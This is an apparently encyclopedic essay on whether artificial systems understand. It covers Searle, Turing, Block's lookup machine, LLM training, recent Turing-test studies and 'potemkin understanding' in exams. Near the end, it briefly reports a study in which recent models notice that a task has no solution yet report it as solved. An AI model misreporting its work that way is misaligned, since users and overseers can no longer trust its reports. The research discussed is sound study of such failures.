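# Correct Answers, Understanding and Meaning of One's Own in Artificial Systems

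## What does it mean to ask whether a machine understands?

Philosophers, cognitive scientists and computer scientists study machine understanding, or what artificial systems grasp, if anything, when they give correct answers. In 1637 René Descartes wrote that nobody could conceive of a machine arranging words to answer sensibly whatever people said in its presence, though even the dullest men can do it. Large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, appear to do this, as Millière and Buckner point out in *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026).

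In 2025, researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small LLM now several generations old, for the capital of the state that Dallas is in, and it correctly answered "Austin". Keller and Eisenmann (2026) recount the case in *Understanding Large Language Models* because the researchers also looked inside the network, where they found one step from Dallas to Texas and another from Texas to Austin.

The answer "Austin" raises two different questions. The first, about evidence, is whether the answer shows that the model understands anything about American geography, or whether the model could have got it right in some other way. The second, about meaning, is whether the word "Austin", or the network activity behind it, is about a city in Texas for the model, or only for the people who read the word.

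The philosopher John Searle made a similar distinction in 1980. His critics had argued that we credit other people with understanding because of how they behave, so we must credit a computer that behaves equally well. Searle replied, in a passage reprinted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, that the problem was what he attributes to other people when he says they have mental states, not how he knows that they have them.

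People easily move between treating performance as evidence of understanding and treating it as part of understanding. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with an invented example. Two programs predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP holds a finite table of observed distances and gets 83% of a test right. EQUATION computes d = ½gt², which ignores air friction, and gets only 76%. Two scientists accept these scores. One thinks performance is at least part of understanding and ranks LOOK-UP higher. The other treats the scores as indirect evidence and ranks EQUATION higher, because the formula captures how distance depends on time. But LOOK-UP fails when given a time that is missing from its table, while EQUATION succeeds. So even someone who cares only about performance has a reason to prefer EQUATION if the test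 includes new cases.

None of this addresses the question of meaning. In both programs, the output stands for a distance because a programmer decided it would and users read it that way. Adding two people to the example gives all four combinations.

| | Others supply the meaning | The meaning is its own |
|---|---|---|
| No grasp of how distance depends on time | LOOK-UP | A pupil who has learned the table by heart |
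| Some grasp of how distance depends on time | EQUATION | A physicist who can derive the formula |

The pupil's thoughts are about falling stones whether or not anyone interprets them, yet the pupil has no idea what would happen on the Moon. EQUATION is the reverse case. Putting it in the bottom row takes the second scientist's side, and a philosopher who thinks that understanding requires meaning of one's own would leave that box empty. People disagree about where an LLM belongs, and a person can be fairly sure of the row while having no idea about the column.

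### The terms of the debate

Philosophers call the property of being about something *intentionality*. The term does not refer to doing things on purpose. A thought about a chair has intentionality, and so does a thought about Superman, even though he does not exist.

On the usual view, a person's belief that it will rain has original (or "intrinsic") intentionality, meaning that it is about the weather whether or not anybody interprets the believer. A map of Texas has derived intentionality, since it is about Texas only because people made it and read it that way. Searle held that words are like the map in that their meaning depends on the more basic, biological intentionality of minds, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. He used the term "as-if intentionality" for cases with no real intentionality, such as a thermostat that is said to "perceive" a change in temperature.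 The description is only a figure of speech, since the thermostat perceives nothing.

This three-way scheme matters for LLMs because their output can be classified in more than one way. According to Millière and Buckner, the philosopher Emma Borg holds that an LLM's sentences carry real meaning inherited from the human linguistic community, while the LLM itself lacks original intentionality. On her view, the output belongs with the map. Someone who thinks that chatbots only seem to say things would class it with the thermostat.

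Syntax is the form of symbols and the rules for handling them, and semantics is what the symbols mean. A clerk who reads no Russian can still file Russian index cards in alphabetical order by matching the letters against a chart. This work is purely syntactic because it doesn't depend on what the cards mean. In Searle's Chinese room, a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following a rulebook. The thought experiment depends on the premise that "syntax doesn't suffice for semantics", as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* puts it.

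Performance is what a system does on a task, and competence is the capacity that the task is meant to reveal. Either can occur without the other. A good driver may fail the driving test from nerves, and a bad one may pass because the examiner happens to choose the one route they have rehearsed. Millière and Buckner therefore treat performance as evidence of competence, while allowing that further evidence can overturn the conclusion, and this is also the right way to interpret an AI's test results.

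"Understand" is ambiguous. Linguistic understanding is knowing what a sentence means. Most newspaper readers know what "The central bank raised rates to defend the currency" means, but they lack the understanding of the subject needed to explain why that would work. A mechanic may understand gearboxes but not a Portuguese manual that describes one. Philosophers commonly say that understanding a subject means seeing how its parts fit together, and that it comes in degrees. Chen and colleagues cite James Woodward's more concrete account, in which a person who understands a system can answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different.

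Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, defines understanding in a way designed to fit machines. On this definition, to understand some feature of a system, an agent must have a model of it inside that is good enough to capture regularities that really exist. Stable principles must also link the model to the system, and the agent must be able to make reliable predictions with it. Freeborn argues that today's deep learning systems often meet this standard but fall short of the scientific ideal, partly because what they learn unifies its subject only weakly. The definition does not require original intentionality, so showing that a system satisfies it would not settle whether the system has meaning of its own.

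People can disagree about whether a machine understands because they apply different criteria. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, sorts these criteria into three kinds: how the system behaves, how its inner states are organised, and whether it has the right connection to the outside world. Chen and colleagues add subjective experience as a possible further requirement. They imagine four scientists arguing over whether an AI system understands anxiety. One has decoded its inner representations, another has its benchmark scores, a third knows its history, and the fourth has an account of what, if anything, it experiences. The four could share all their data and still disagree about whether the system understands.

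Nguyen concludes that disputes over whether a machine understands often depend less on the facts than on assumptions about what understanding requires. That seems right about much of the public argument. The facts still matter, since anyone who judges understanding by a system's inner organisation has good reason to care what researchers find inside a network.

### What "meaning from within" can mean

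Someone who says that a system's meaning comes from within may be making any of three claims:

- *Nobody else confers it.* The state would be about its object even if no one ever used or interpreted the system.
- *What is inside fixes it entirely.* Any two systems with exactly the same inner states would have to mean the same things.
- *The system's own activity keeps it up*, somewhat as an animal keeps itself alive.

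Writers often run these claims together, so that an objection to one passes for an objection to all of them. A case from Chen and colleagues helps separate them. An AI therapist has learned about a patient, Alex, over many sessions. Sessions with a different woman, Alex B., would have left the system in exactly the same internal state, but it has never met her. The therapist seems to understand Alex but not Alex B. If so, whom its states are about depends on its history as well as on what is inside it. But nothing in the case requires a third person to declare that the states are about Alex.

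Some theories ground meaning in learned function. In the version Millière and Buckner describe, an inner state represents whatever evolution or learning selected it to carry information about. An interpreter doesn't have to supply this meaning, but the system's internals alone don't determine it either, because the history of selection lies partly outside the system. The theory can also allow a designer's intentions to assign a state's function in some artificial systems. In those cases the designer gives the state its meaning, even though the state operates entirely inside the machine.

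From the 1970s on, many philosophers came to think that words and thoughts get their meaning from causal connections with the world. Hilary Putnam argued that a brain in a vat, fed a simulated world by a computer, could not even wonder whether it was in a vat, because its word "vat" would not refer to vats. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Searle resisted this shift and continued to treat meaning as subjective and bound up with consciousness.

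On one theory, a concept's meaning is its role in a web of inferences. The purely internal version of this theory can also treat meaning as determined entirely by what is inside the system, but it does not require the system to maintain itself. Tom Ziemke has argued that a robot with layered systems of bodily regulation might ground meaning. On this view, the system's own activity matters a great deal, but meaning need not be determined entirely by what is inside the system, because a body regulates itself in an environment.

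### How a large language model works

An LLM handles text as tokens, which may be words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces the pieces with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The pieces need not mean anything. The network turns each number into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through many layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information from other tokens into each vector. The vector for "bat" may start out with features of both animals and sports, and lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier in the text.

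The last layer yields a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given the tokens so far:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

After "To be or not to", most of the probability should go to "be". During pretraining, developers run the network over text, often trillions of words, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the network's weights, the strengths of its connections, to reduce a penalty. For each token, the penalty is −log P, where P is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but follows instructions badly.

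Post-training changes that. Developers train the network further on examples of instructions with good responses, then on human judgments of which outputs are more helpful, honest and harmless. This training alters the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, which is why Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, warns against picturing it as a filter added to a neutral core.

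The most advanced models go through another training stage, in which they learn to write out reasoning before they answer. Each token a model writes becomes part of its input for the next one, so it can work through problems that need more sequential steps than a single pass through its layers allows. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that the written steps can differ from the ones that produce the answer.

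The weights stay fixed while the model is in use. Software picks a token from the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Most products also give the model standing instructions, search and other tools, and these additions can matter a lot. Lin cites GeneGPT, an early system that connected an LLM to online genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a genomics test on which LLMs without tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. So anyone asking whether "the AI" understands genetics has to specify whether they mean the network alone or the network together with its databases.

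### "It only predicts the next word"

People often argue that LLMs cannot reason or understand because all they do is predict the next word. Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist, supported the premise by calling next-token prediction "an engineering fact" about LLMs, but he added that it turns out to be enough for solving reasoning problems that a model has never seen.

Millière and Buckner call the inference the redescription fallacy and find two mistakes in it. It leaves out post-training, which optimises the model for things other than predicting text. It also equates a system's training objective with a complete description of what the system does.

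Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, develop the point about post-training with two household products. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner. After children began playing with it, the makers improved it as a toy, adding colours and moulds, so it is now a toy. WD-40 was designed to displace water. People also use it as a lubricant, but its makers seem never to have reworked the basic formula for that purpose, so on this view it remains a water displacer that happens to lubricate. LLMs resemble Play-Doh because developers have since optimised them for answering questions and giving advice.

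The same paper also responds to those who want as austere a description as possible and so say that an LLM only predicts words. They could go further and say that it only multiplies numbers. Hardly anyone does, because training shaped the arithmetic to predict tokens. By the same reasoning, once further training has shaped those predictions to answer questions, we can say that the LLM answers questions.

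This argument from changed function works only for models that have had post-training. For a base model, the argument must rest on the difference between a training objective and a description of what the model does. Keller and Eisenmann make this point by comparing training with evolution. Natural selection has a simple criterion, survival and reproduction, but it has produced animals that defend territory and form social bonds. A simple training objective may likewise produce elaborate inner processing. The two steps from Dallas to Austin are a small example.

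Grzankowski and colleagues also compare a model trained to answer questions about baseball with one trained to give baking advice. Both predict tokens, so token prediction alone cannot explain why the first model answers well about the no-hitters of the 1970s and badly about whisking an egg. A defender of the slogan that models "just" predict tokens may reply that the two models learned from different texts. That is true, but it explains the difference by what each network learned, and not by token prediction alone.

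These points defeat a bad argument against machine understanding, but they do not give a good reason to think machines understand. Grzankowski and colleagues claim only that a next-word predictor could in principle be sensitive to meaning, and expressly set aside whether LLMs are. The training objective still matters to what a model is like. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) conjectured that next-word prediction shapes the basic nature of LLMs more than instruction tuning does, because models spend much longer training on it. Developers have since added training for written reasoning, so the conjecture needs new tests on current models.

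## Could a system give every right answer and understand nothing?

A training objective does not settle what a model understands, so most people judge a model by its answers. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed judging machines by their answers alone. He thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to discuss, and that polling people on how they use the words would be an absurd way to answer it. He replaced it with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room. The interrogator tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead them. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

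Researchers today usually run Turing's imitation game with a human and a machine who each try to convince an interrogator that they are the human. They communicate by typing, so the interrogator can't see or hear them but can ask about almost anything, from sonnets to chess. Turing admitted that a machine might think but fail the game because it thinks differently from a human, much as a man pretending to be a computer would fail because of his slow arithmetic. But he saw no need to worry about this if a machine could play the game well.

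Turing also predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on AI imitations of particular people, points out that this prediction was separate from the test's pass mark, though people often confuse the two.

Turing worked hardest to answer an objection from the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had said that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and knew that it had written it. Turing replied that, taken strictly, this means the only way to be sure a machine thinks is to be the machine. He added that by the same standard nobody could be sure that anyone else thinks, and that in practice we follow the "polite convention" that everyone does.

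Turing wrote that examiners already use conversation to tell a student who understands from one who has learned the answers parrot fashion. In his example, a machine has written "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day", and an examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well. The machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner says that "a winter's day" would scan, and the machine answers that nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing doubted that Jefferson would dismiss a machine that could keep this up as "an easy contrivance", a phrase Turing took to cover devices like a recording of someone reading a sonnet.

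### How language models have done

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers. Each interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system side by side for up to five minutes, then chose which one was human. The table shows the share of 1,023 games in which the interrogator chose the machine as the human. Guessing would give 50%. ELIZA is a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. The "persona" was a set of instructions to act as an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

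| System | Undergraduates | Online workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 was judged human more often than the humans it was up against. In earlier three-party tests of older LLMs, interrogators had correctly identified the machine more than 90% of the time. The GPT-4.5 games lasted five minutes, with a median of only eight messages, so Jones and Bergen ran another 396 games of fifteen minutes each, with GPT-5 replacing GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. Models passed at that length too, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*.

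Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to fail in Finnish, which has much less training text and whose formal and everyday forms differ widely. Games had no time limit and lasted 30 to 100 minutes. ChatGPT 5.2 passed. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 wrong and 3 undecided. That is too few games to rule out some real ability to tell the model from a human, but detection was much easier a few years earlier. The gap between models and humans is narrowing on other tasks too. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026), in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, ran 72,191 tests on tasks that included conversation, image captioning and estimating colours.

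In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, 61% involved small talk and only 12% tested knowledge or reasoning. Interrogators most often cited style, such as a typo, as the reason for their verdict. The Finnish judges relied heavily on slang and grammar, and they were wrong more often than right when they did. Ignorance was one of the better clues in the American study, since a witness who didn't know something that any AI should know was probably a person. Turing anticipated this in his specimen dialogue, where the witness takes thirty seconds to add 34957 and 70764 and gives 105621, which is 100 too low.

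The persona result shows that these scores are weak evidence of understanding. GPT-4.5's score rose from 36% to 73% because its instructions changed. The network's weights were the same in both conditions, so the extra wins must reflect better acting rather than any new understanding of the world. Benjamin Bergen suggested in the university's statement that models may be less able to work out for themselves how to seem human. Models may already have overcome that limit, because ChatGPT 5.2 wrote its own role instructions for the Finnish test from the same description of the experiment that the human players received.

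### Block's lookup machine

ELIZA won almost a quarter of its games, and nobody thinks it understands anything. It looks for key words. If someone types "My father is afraid of everybody", it finds "father" and returns a stock question about fathers. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block used ELIZA to argue that whether a machine thinks cannot depend on how gullible its judges are.

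Block therefore removed the judges from Turing's idea and strengthened it. In this version, intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He then described a machine that has this capacity but, he argued, no intelligence.

Imagine a large team of programmers who write down every possible hour-long typed conversation between two people in which one side always makes sense. To keep that side consistent, they might write the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. They store the list in a machine. When someone types a sentence A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. The person types C. The machine then finds the conversations that begin with A, B, C, picks one and prints its fourth sentence. It continues until the hour is up.

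Block's machine can discuss winter's days and Mr Pickwick as well as Turing's imagined sonneteer. It is, in effect, the recording that Turing dismissed, but long enough to pass the oral examination. Block said it "has the intelligence of a toaster". Any clever pun it makes is one that a programmer thought of and typed in.

Block's objection is to one way of producing replies, not to every program that people write. He said that if engineers build a machine that learns and solves problems, the intelligence it shows is its own, just as a child's intelligence is the child's own even if it is largely the work of the parents. Searle's Chinese room argument, published a year earlier, was meant to apply to every program.

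In Block's other example, a person plays two chess grandmasters at once, with the white pieces on one board and the black pieces on the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves to the other board. The games are brilliant, but we can learn nothing from them about that person's ability. So we already accept that excellent performance can mislead when the skill behind it is someone else's.

### How big the table would be

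Suppose that a conversation has 100 words in all and that each could be any of 10,000 words. The number of possible strings is

10,000¹⁰⁰ = (10⁴)¹⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁰⁰

Most of these strings are gibberish, but even if only ten words would make sense at each point, 10¹⁰⁰ strings of 100 words would remain. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so storing one string per atom would take 10²⁰ universes. Saying 100 words takes less than a minute. Block considered an estimate of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings for an hour of conversation.

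The machine can save space by storing a tree with a single reply to each remark, so that it branches only on the interrogator's words. If the interrogator types 50 of the 100 words and has ten choices for each, the tree has 10⁵⁰ branches, about the number of atoms in the Earth. But the machine must respond sensibly to anything, including nonsense, and Jones and Bergen's interrogators were most accurate when they typed something strange. With the full vocabulary allowed, the tree has 10²⁰⁰ branches. Block also suggested restricting the conversation to Basic English, a simplified version with 850 words, but that still allows about 10²⁹³ strings of 100 words.

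None of this bothered Block, and he was right, because his target was the behaviourist analysis of what intelligence is. A single possible counterexample refutes an analysis, even if nobody could build it. If his machine is logically possible and isn't intelligent, then sensible behaviour doesn't logically entail intelligence.

Behaviour can still be good evidence of understanding without proving it. Footprints in fresh snow are excellent evidence that someone walked there, even though someone could have made them by lowering a pair of boots from a helicopter. How strongly behaviour supports understanding depends on how likely the behaviour would be without it. The possibility that a machine too big for the universe could give every right answer without understanding hardly changes that likelihood for a machine that fits in a building.

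### Any real system must compress

Many people in AI drew a more positive lesson. A system of feasible size cannot store a reply for every conversation, so it must exploit regularities and apply the same procedure to many inputs. A table of the sums of all pairs of numbers up to 99,999 needs ten billion entries. A child can add the same numbers using the sums of single digits and a rule for carrying. Block quotes the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who held that the task of intelligence is to avert the "exponential explosion of search". On this view, we could count a system as intelligent if it replies sensibly without such an explosion.

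Block answered that this gives him what he wanted, because it adds a condition on what happens inside the machine. He also doubted that the condition was the right one, because human brains may only postpone the explosion for long enough to be useful. In that case, people would not count as intelligent under a strict version of the rule. He also described a different machine that passes even the strict version by calculating the movements of all the particles in your body to imitate you. It solves the same equations over and over, so longer conversations cause no explosion. Block thought that when this machine types out your philosophical opinions, it is calculating trajectories and not doing philosophy.

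That last verdict is much less obvious than the one about the toaster, since a complete simulation of a person contains at least the organisation of the person's brain. But Block's general point holds. Compression rules out the giant table without showing what has replaced it, and in a short test the replacement might be fairly crude. Block suggested combining a modest number of stored conversations with tricks like ELIZA's.

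LLMs are not lookup tables. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion weights, which at 16 bits each come to about 6.5 × 10¹² bits, far too few to store 10¹⁰⁰ conversations. Millière and Buckner cite studies showing that models memorise some passages of their training text word for word, but that their capacity for this is limited and that they also produce text not found in the training data. So when an LLM answers a question that nobody has asked before, it must have worked out the answer by some more general procedure, which may or may not amount to understanding.

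### The same outputs from different insides

Centaur is a language model built to predict human behaviour. Researchers made it by further training Llama 3.1 70B on more than ten million decisions people made in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicts people's choices well across many kinds of task, and its makers present it as a step towards a unified theory of the human mind.

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, see this as an example of the "ascription fallacy", which is to observe that a machine performs like a person, conclude that it works like a person, and then use theories of human thinking to explain what it does. This is a mistake because many different inner organisations can produce the same outputs. Aeroplanes and birds both fly, but a theory of flapping won't explain how an aeroplane flies. Centaur was also trained to match people's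 choices, so we should expect a good match whatever mechanism it ended up with.

The same paper tests this with the two-step task, a standard experiment in which people make two choices in a row and learn from the rewards. Other language models, which were given a description of the task but not trained on it, matched human choices about as well as Centaur did, and some of the differences were not statistically significant. Centaur's makers had also reported that its internal activity became more like human brain activity after training, but Da Pelo and colleagues found high similarity in models without that training. These results weaken the claim that a good fit singles out Centaur as a model of the mind. They can't show that Centaur lacks human-like mechanisms, because the other models are also language models and may work in much the same way.

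A difference in mechanism doesn't show a lack of intelligence either. Block imagined Martians who trade with us and write for our journals, but whose psychology works quite differently from ours. He thought it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent. The ascription fallacy is a mistake about *how* a system does something. To conclude from this that the system doesn't understand, we would need to know that it works more like the lookup machine than like the Martians.

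In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, a study of whether AI systems are conscious, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view of behaviour. They rank descriptions of a system in five levels, with behaviour as the coarsest. In their worked assessments, they give more weight to evidence about finer organisation than to evidence from behaviour.

### Imitation as a rival explanation

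Turing's polite convention works well for people. When a friend describes being heartbroken, we have good reason to believe it, partly because our friend is built much as we are and has lived a similar life. An LLM that produces the same words has learned from a great deal of writing by people who were heartbroken. We would expect it to describe heartbreak fluently whether or not it understood heartbreak at all, so its fluency is weak evidence that it does.

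Jones and Bergen found signs of this in their games. Asking witnesses about human experiences was one of the least effective ways to identify the human, and they suggest that such answers are easy to imitate because the training text has so much about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face. But Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers, in which an LLM knew the slang and the facts but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

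Segersven and Henttonen argue that people who dismiss a pass as surface mimicry underestimate how much competence fluent conversation takes. That seems right where the answers can be checked. A model can learn how people talk about sums from their writing, but to imitate someone who correctly adds two long numbers that have never appeared together before, it has to get the sum right. Imitation is therefore a much stronger rival explanation when a chatbot describes its feelings than when it solves a new problem.

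## What do test scores and proofs show about understanding?

A school exam covers only a tiny part of its subject, yet it usually works. A pupil who adds ten pairs of fractions correctly can almost certainly add an eleventh, because people make only a few, predictable kinds of mistakes with fractions. One well-chosen question exposes such a mistake. A pupil who thinks that ½ + ⅓ = ⅖ has added the tops and the bottoms separately, and will probably do the same with the next pair.

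Developers give LLMs many of the exams people take, and often treat a high score as a sign that the model understands the subject. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues argue that this makes sense only if LLMs misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do. A model that misunderstands a concept in a way people don't could still pass an exam on it. They call this "potemkin understanding", after the façades that supposedly made poor Russian villages look prosperous.

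### Keystones and potemkins

Their argument has a formal version. Take a concept, such as the haiku, and let X be the set of all strings of text that are relevant to it, including possible definitions and poems that might be haikus. An interpretation of the concept is a function f: X → {0, 1}, which gives 1 to the strings that it counts as valid and 0 to the rest. There is one correct interpretation, f\*. The set F_h contains all the interpretations that people might have, right or wrong. A keystone set S is then a smallest possible set of strings such that

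if f ∈ F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*.

In other words, no person can get every question in the keystone set right while still misunderstanding the concept.

A haiku has three lines of five, seven and five syllables. Suppose people misunderstand haikus in only two ways. Some think the middle line has eight syllables (the paper's example), and others think any three-line poem is a haiku. The table shows which poems each interpretation counts as haikus.

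| Interpretation | A 5-7-5 poem | A 5-8-5 poem | A 5-7-5 poem with the word "quiet" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Yes | No | Yes |
| The middle line has eight syllables | No | Yes | No |
| Any three-line poem | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5-7-5, but without the letter q | Yes | No | No |

The 5-8-5 poem alone is a keystone set, because both groups of confused people wrongly accept it. But no person has the interpretation in the last row. An LLM that had it would correctly reject the 5-8-5 poem and pass the test, but it would also reject valid haikus about quiet ponds. This is potemkin understanding, where the model's interpretation f matches the correct interpretation f\* on every x in the keystone set S, but f ≠ f\*. Each string that the model gets wrong is a "potemkin".

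Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that exams for people are valid tests of LLMs if F_l, the set of interpretations that LLMs can have, is the same as F_h, the set that people can have. It would be enough for F_l to be a subset of F_h, because only misunderstandings that LLMs can have and people can't would make the exams invalid.

### Defining a concept and using it

To find out how common potemkins are, Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as their keystones, reasoning that a person who can clearly define a haiku understands what one is. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. Of the models' definitions, 94.2% were correct.

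Each model then had to use the concepts it had defined. Classification meant deciding whether an example fit the concept, such as whether two words form a slant rhyme. Generation meant producing an example under constraints, such as a passage about friendship that uses dialogue and contains the word "gravity". Editing meant changing an example so that it became, or stopped being, an instance. In the best-known failure, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that the word didn't rhyme.

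The potemkin rate is the share of these questions that a model gets wrong after defining the concept correctly. The published figure for classification, however, is twice that share.

| Use | Published potemkin rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | 0.55 | 27.5% |
| Generation | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing | 0.40 | 40% |

The classification error rate is doubled so that random guessing scores 1, since a model that guesses on yes-or-no questions gets half of them wrong. Generation and editing can't be done by picking between two answers, so those columns need no such adjustment. An online critic of the paper halved all three columns, which makes the error rates for generation and editing look half as high as they were. According to the caption, only the classification values are scaled, and the detailed results support this. Two models have a generation error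 rate of 1.00 in game theory with a standard error of zero, as happens when a model fails every item. If 1.00 were a doubled error rate of 50%, the standard error would be large.

Mancoridis and colleagues also tested whether models are self-consistent. A model wrote an example of a concept, or a deliberate non-example, and then judged in a fresh conversation whether its own text was an instance of the concept. The average incoherence score was 0.22, which is also doubled, so the models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons before it answers, contradicted itself in under 2% of cases, and GPT-4o in 32%.

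In another automated test, models that had answered an exam question correctly wrote related questions, answered them and graded the answers. Their grades differed from the expected ones about 31% of the time. Claude 3.5, for example, rejected its own correct answer that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins. The reasoning models did no better than average here, and o3-mini's grades differed from the expected ones in a third of cases.

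### Would people do better?

The study has no human baseline. It assumes that people who can define a concept can also use it, but students often memorise definitions for an exam and then can't apply them, so a definition may not be a keystone for people either. Mancoridis and colleagues did add correct classifications to the keystone set, but models that passed the larger set did only slightly better on further questions. They also gave examples of mistakes that no person who understood the concept would make. These examples are convincing, but the researchers selected them, so they don't show how often people would fail the same tasks.

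Someone who understands Pareto optimality could easily fail one of the game theory tasks, which required a three-by-three payoff table with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (outcomes where nobody can do better without someone else doing worse) and sometimes no repeated numbers. In the psychology tasks, models had to say whether posts from a Reddit forum called "AmIOverreacting" showed a particular bias, and their answers were marked against the majority view of three psychologists. DeepSeek-R1, the only one of the seven models that reasons at length, got 9% of the game theory classifications wrong but 41% of the psychological ones. Some of the psychology errors may reflect the vagueness of the question rather than a misunderstanding of the bias.

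More recent studies comparing people and models directly have had mixed results. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that people are inconsistent in everyday reasoning in much the same ways as LLMs. In 15 of 22 combinations of question type and format, a small model's answers matched individual participants' answers as well as the participants' answers matched each other. *CogGym* (2026), which uses many published psychology experiments, found a clear difference between people and models. When researchers repeated experiments with new people, the results agreed with the originals at R² = 0.84, where 1 would be perfect agreement, while Gemini 3.1 Pro reached only 0.62. Models' judgments were also more confident and less varied than people's.

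The *CogGym* result matters more to the keystone argument. If people and models failed equally often but in different ways, exams designed for people could still mislead us about models.

### Having a rule without following it

Another possible explanation for GPT-4o's rhyme is that the model had the right rule, but the rule didn't control which word it wrote. It later said the word didn't rhyme, which supports this. The formal framework has trouble with such a case because a function gives each string only one value, so no single f covers both answers when a model offers a poem as ABAB and then rejects it.

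Queloz and Beckmann (2026) point out in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* that in people, the abilities that go with understanding usually come together. If someone explains a thing well, we can presume that they will also be good at predicting it and reasoning about it. An LLM may have a sound procedure, but other mechanisms that affect the output may override it. A good explanation from an LLM is therefore weaker evidence of other abilities than it would be from a person, and a bad performance is weaker evidence that the understanding is missing.

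*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) supports this reading, at least for small models. It describes a gap between what a model's inner activity encodes about the right answer and the answer the model gives, and a simple adjustment to that activity that narrows the gap. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) is more pessimistic. It also describes models that explain principles perfectly but can't reliably carry them out, but it attributes this to limits in how LLMs are built.

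The seven models in the potemkin study date from 2024 and early 2025, so we can infer little from its rates about how often current models fail. But this kind of failure has not disappeared. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved* (2026) found that recent models may detect that a task has no solution and report one anyway. A user who wants to know whether a model can do something should watch it do that thing rather than rely on its explanation.

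### Right answers from the wrong rule

A potemkin shows up as a wrong answer somewhere else. A shortcut can be harder to notice, because it produces right answers as long as the questions stay similar. The Winograd schema test, once a popular test of common sense, illustrates this. One question says that a tree has fallen on a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired, then asks what "it" is. The answer is the roof, but if "repaired" is replaced with "removed", the answer becomes the tree. Answering correctly was supposed to require knowledge of trees and roofs. But according to Science News' *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests*, LLMs have read about roof repairs far more often than about tree repairs, so they can get the answer from which words usually go together.

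A model's accuracy can also depend on how likely the correct answer is as a sentence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-4 had to decode messages in a simple cipher. It succeeded 51% of the time when the solution was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one, although the procedure is the same for both. Models that reason before answering do much better, but the likelihood of the answer still affects their accuracy somewhat.

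One way to catch shortcuts is to mark the rule a solver gives as well as its answer. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) does this with ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles about simple ideas such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". The set is related to ARC-AGI, a well-known series of reasoning tests for AI, but is easier. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Models usually receive the grids as text, with a digit from 0 to 9 for each colour.

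OpenAI's o3 produced the right grid in up to 77% of the text puzzles, slightly more than the 73% for people. But Beger and colleagues also asked each solver to write down the rule, and judged whether it captured the idea the puzzle's designers intended. When o3 had access to programming tools, about 27% of its correct grids came with a rule that was wrong, or that worked but wasn't the intended one. The figure for people was about 7%, although for about another 19% of their correct grids they gave no rule or one too unclear to judge.

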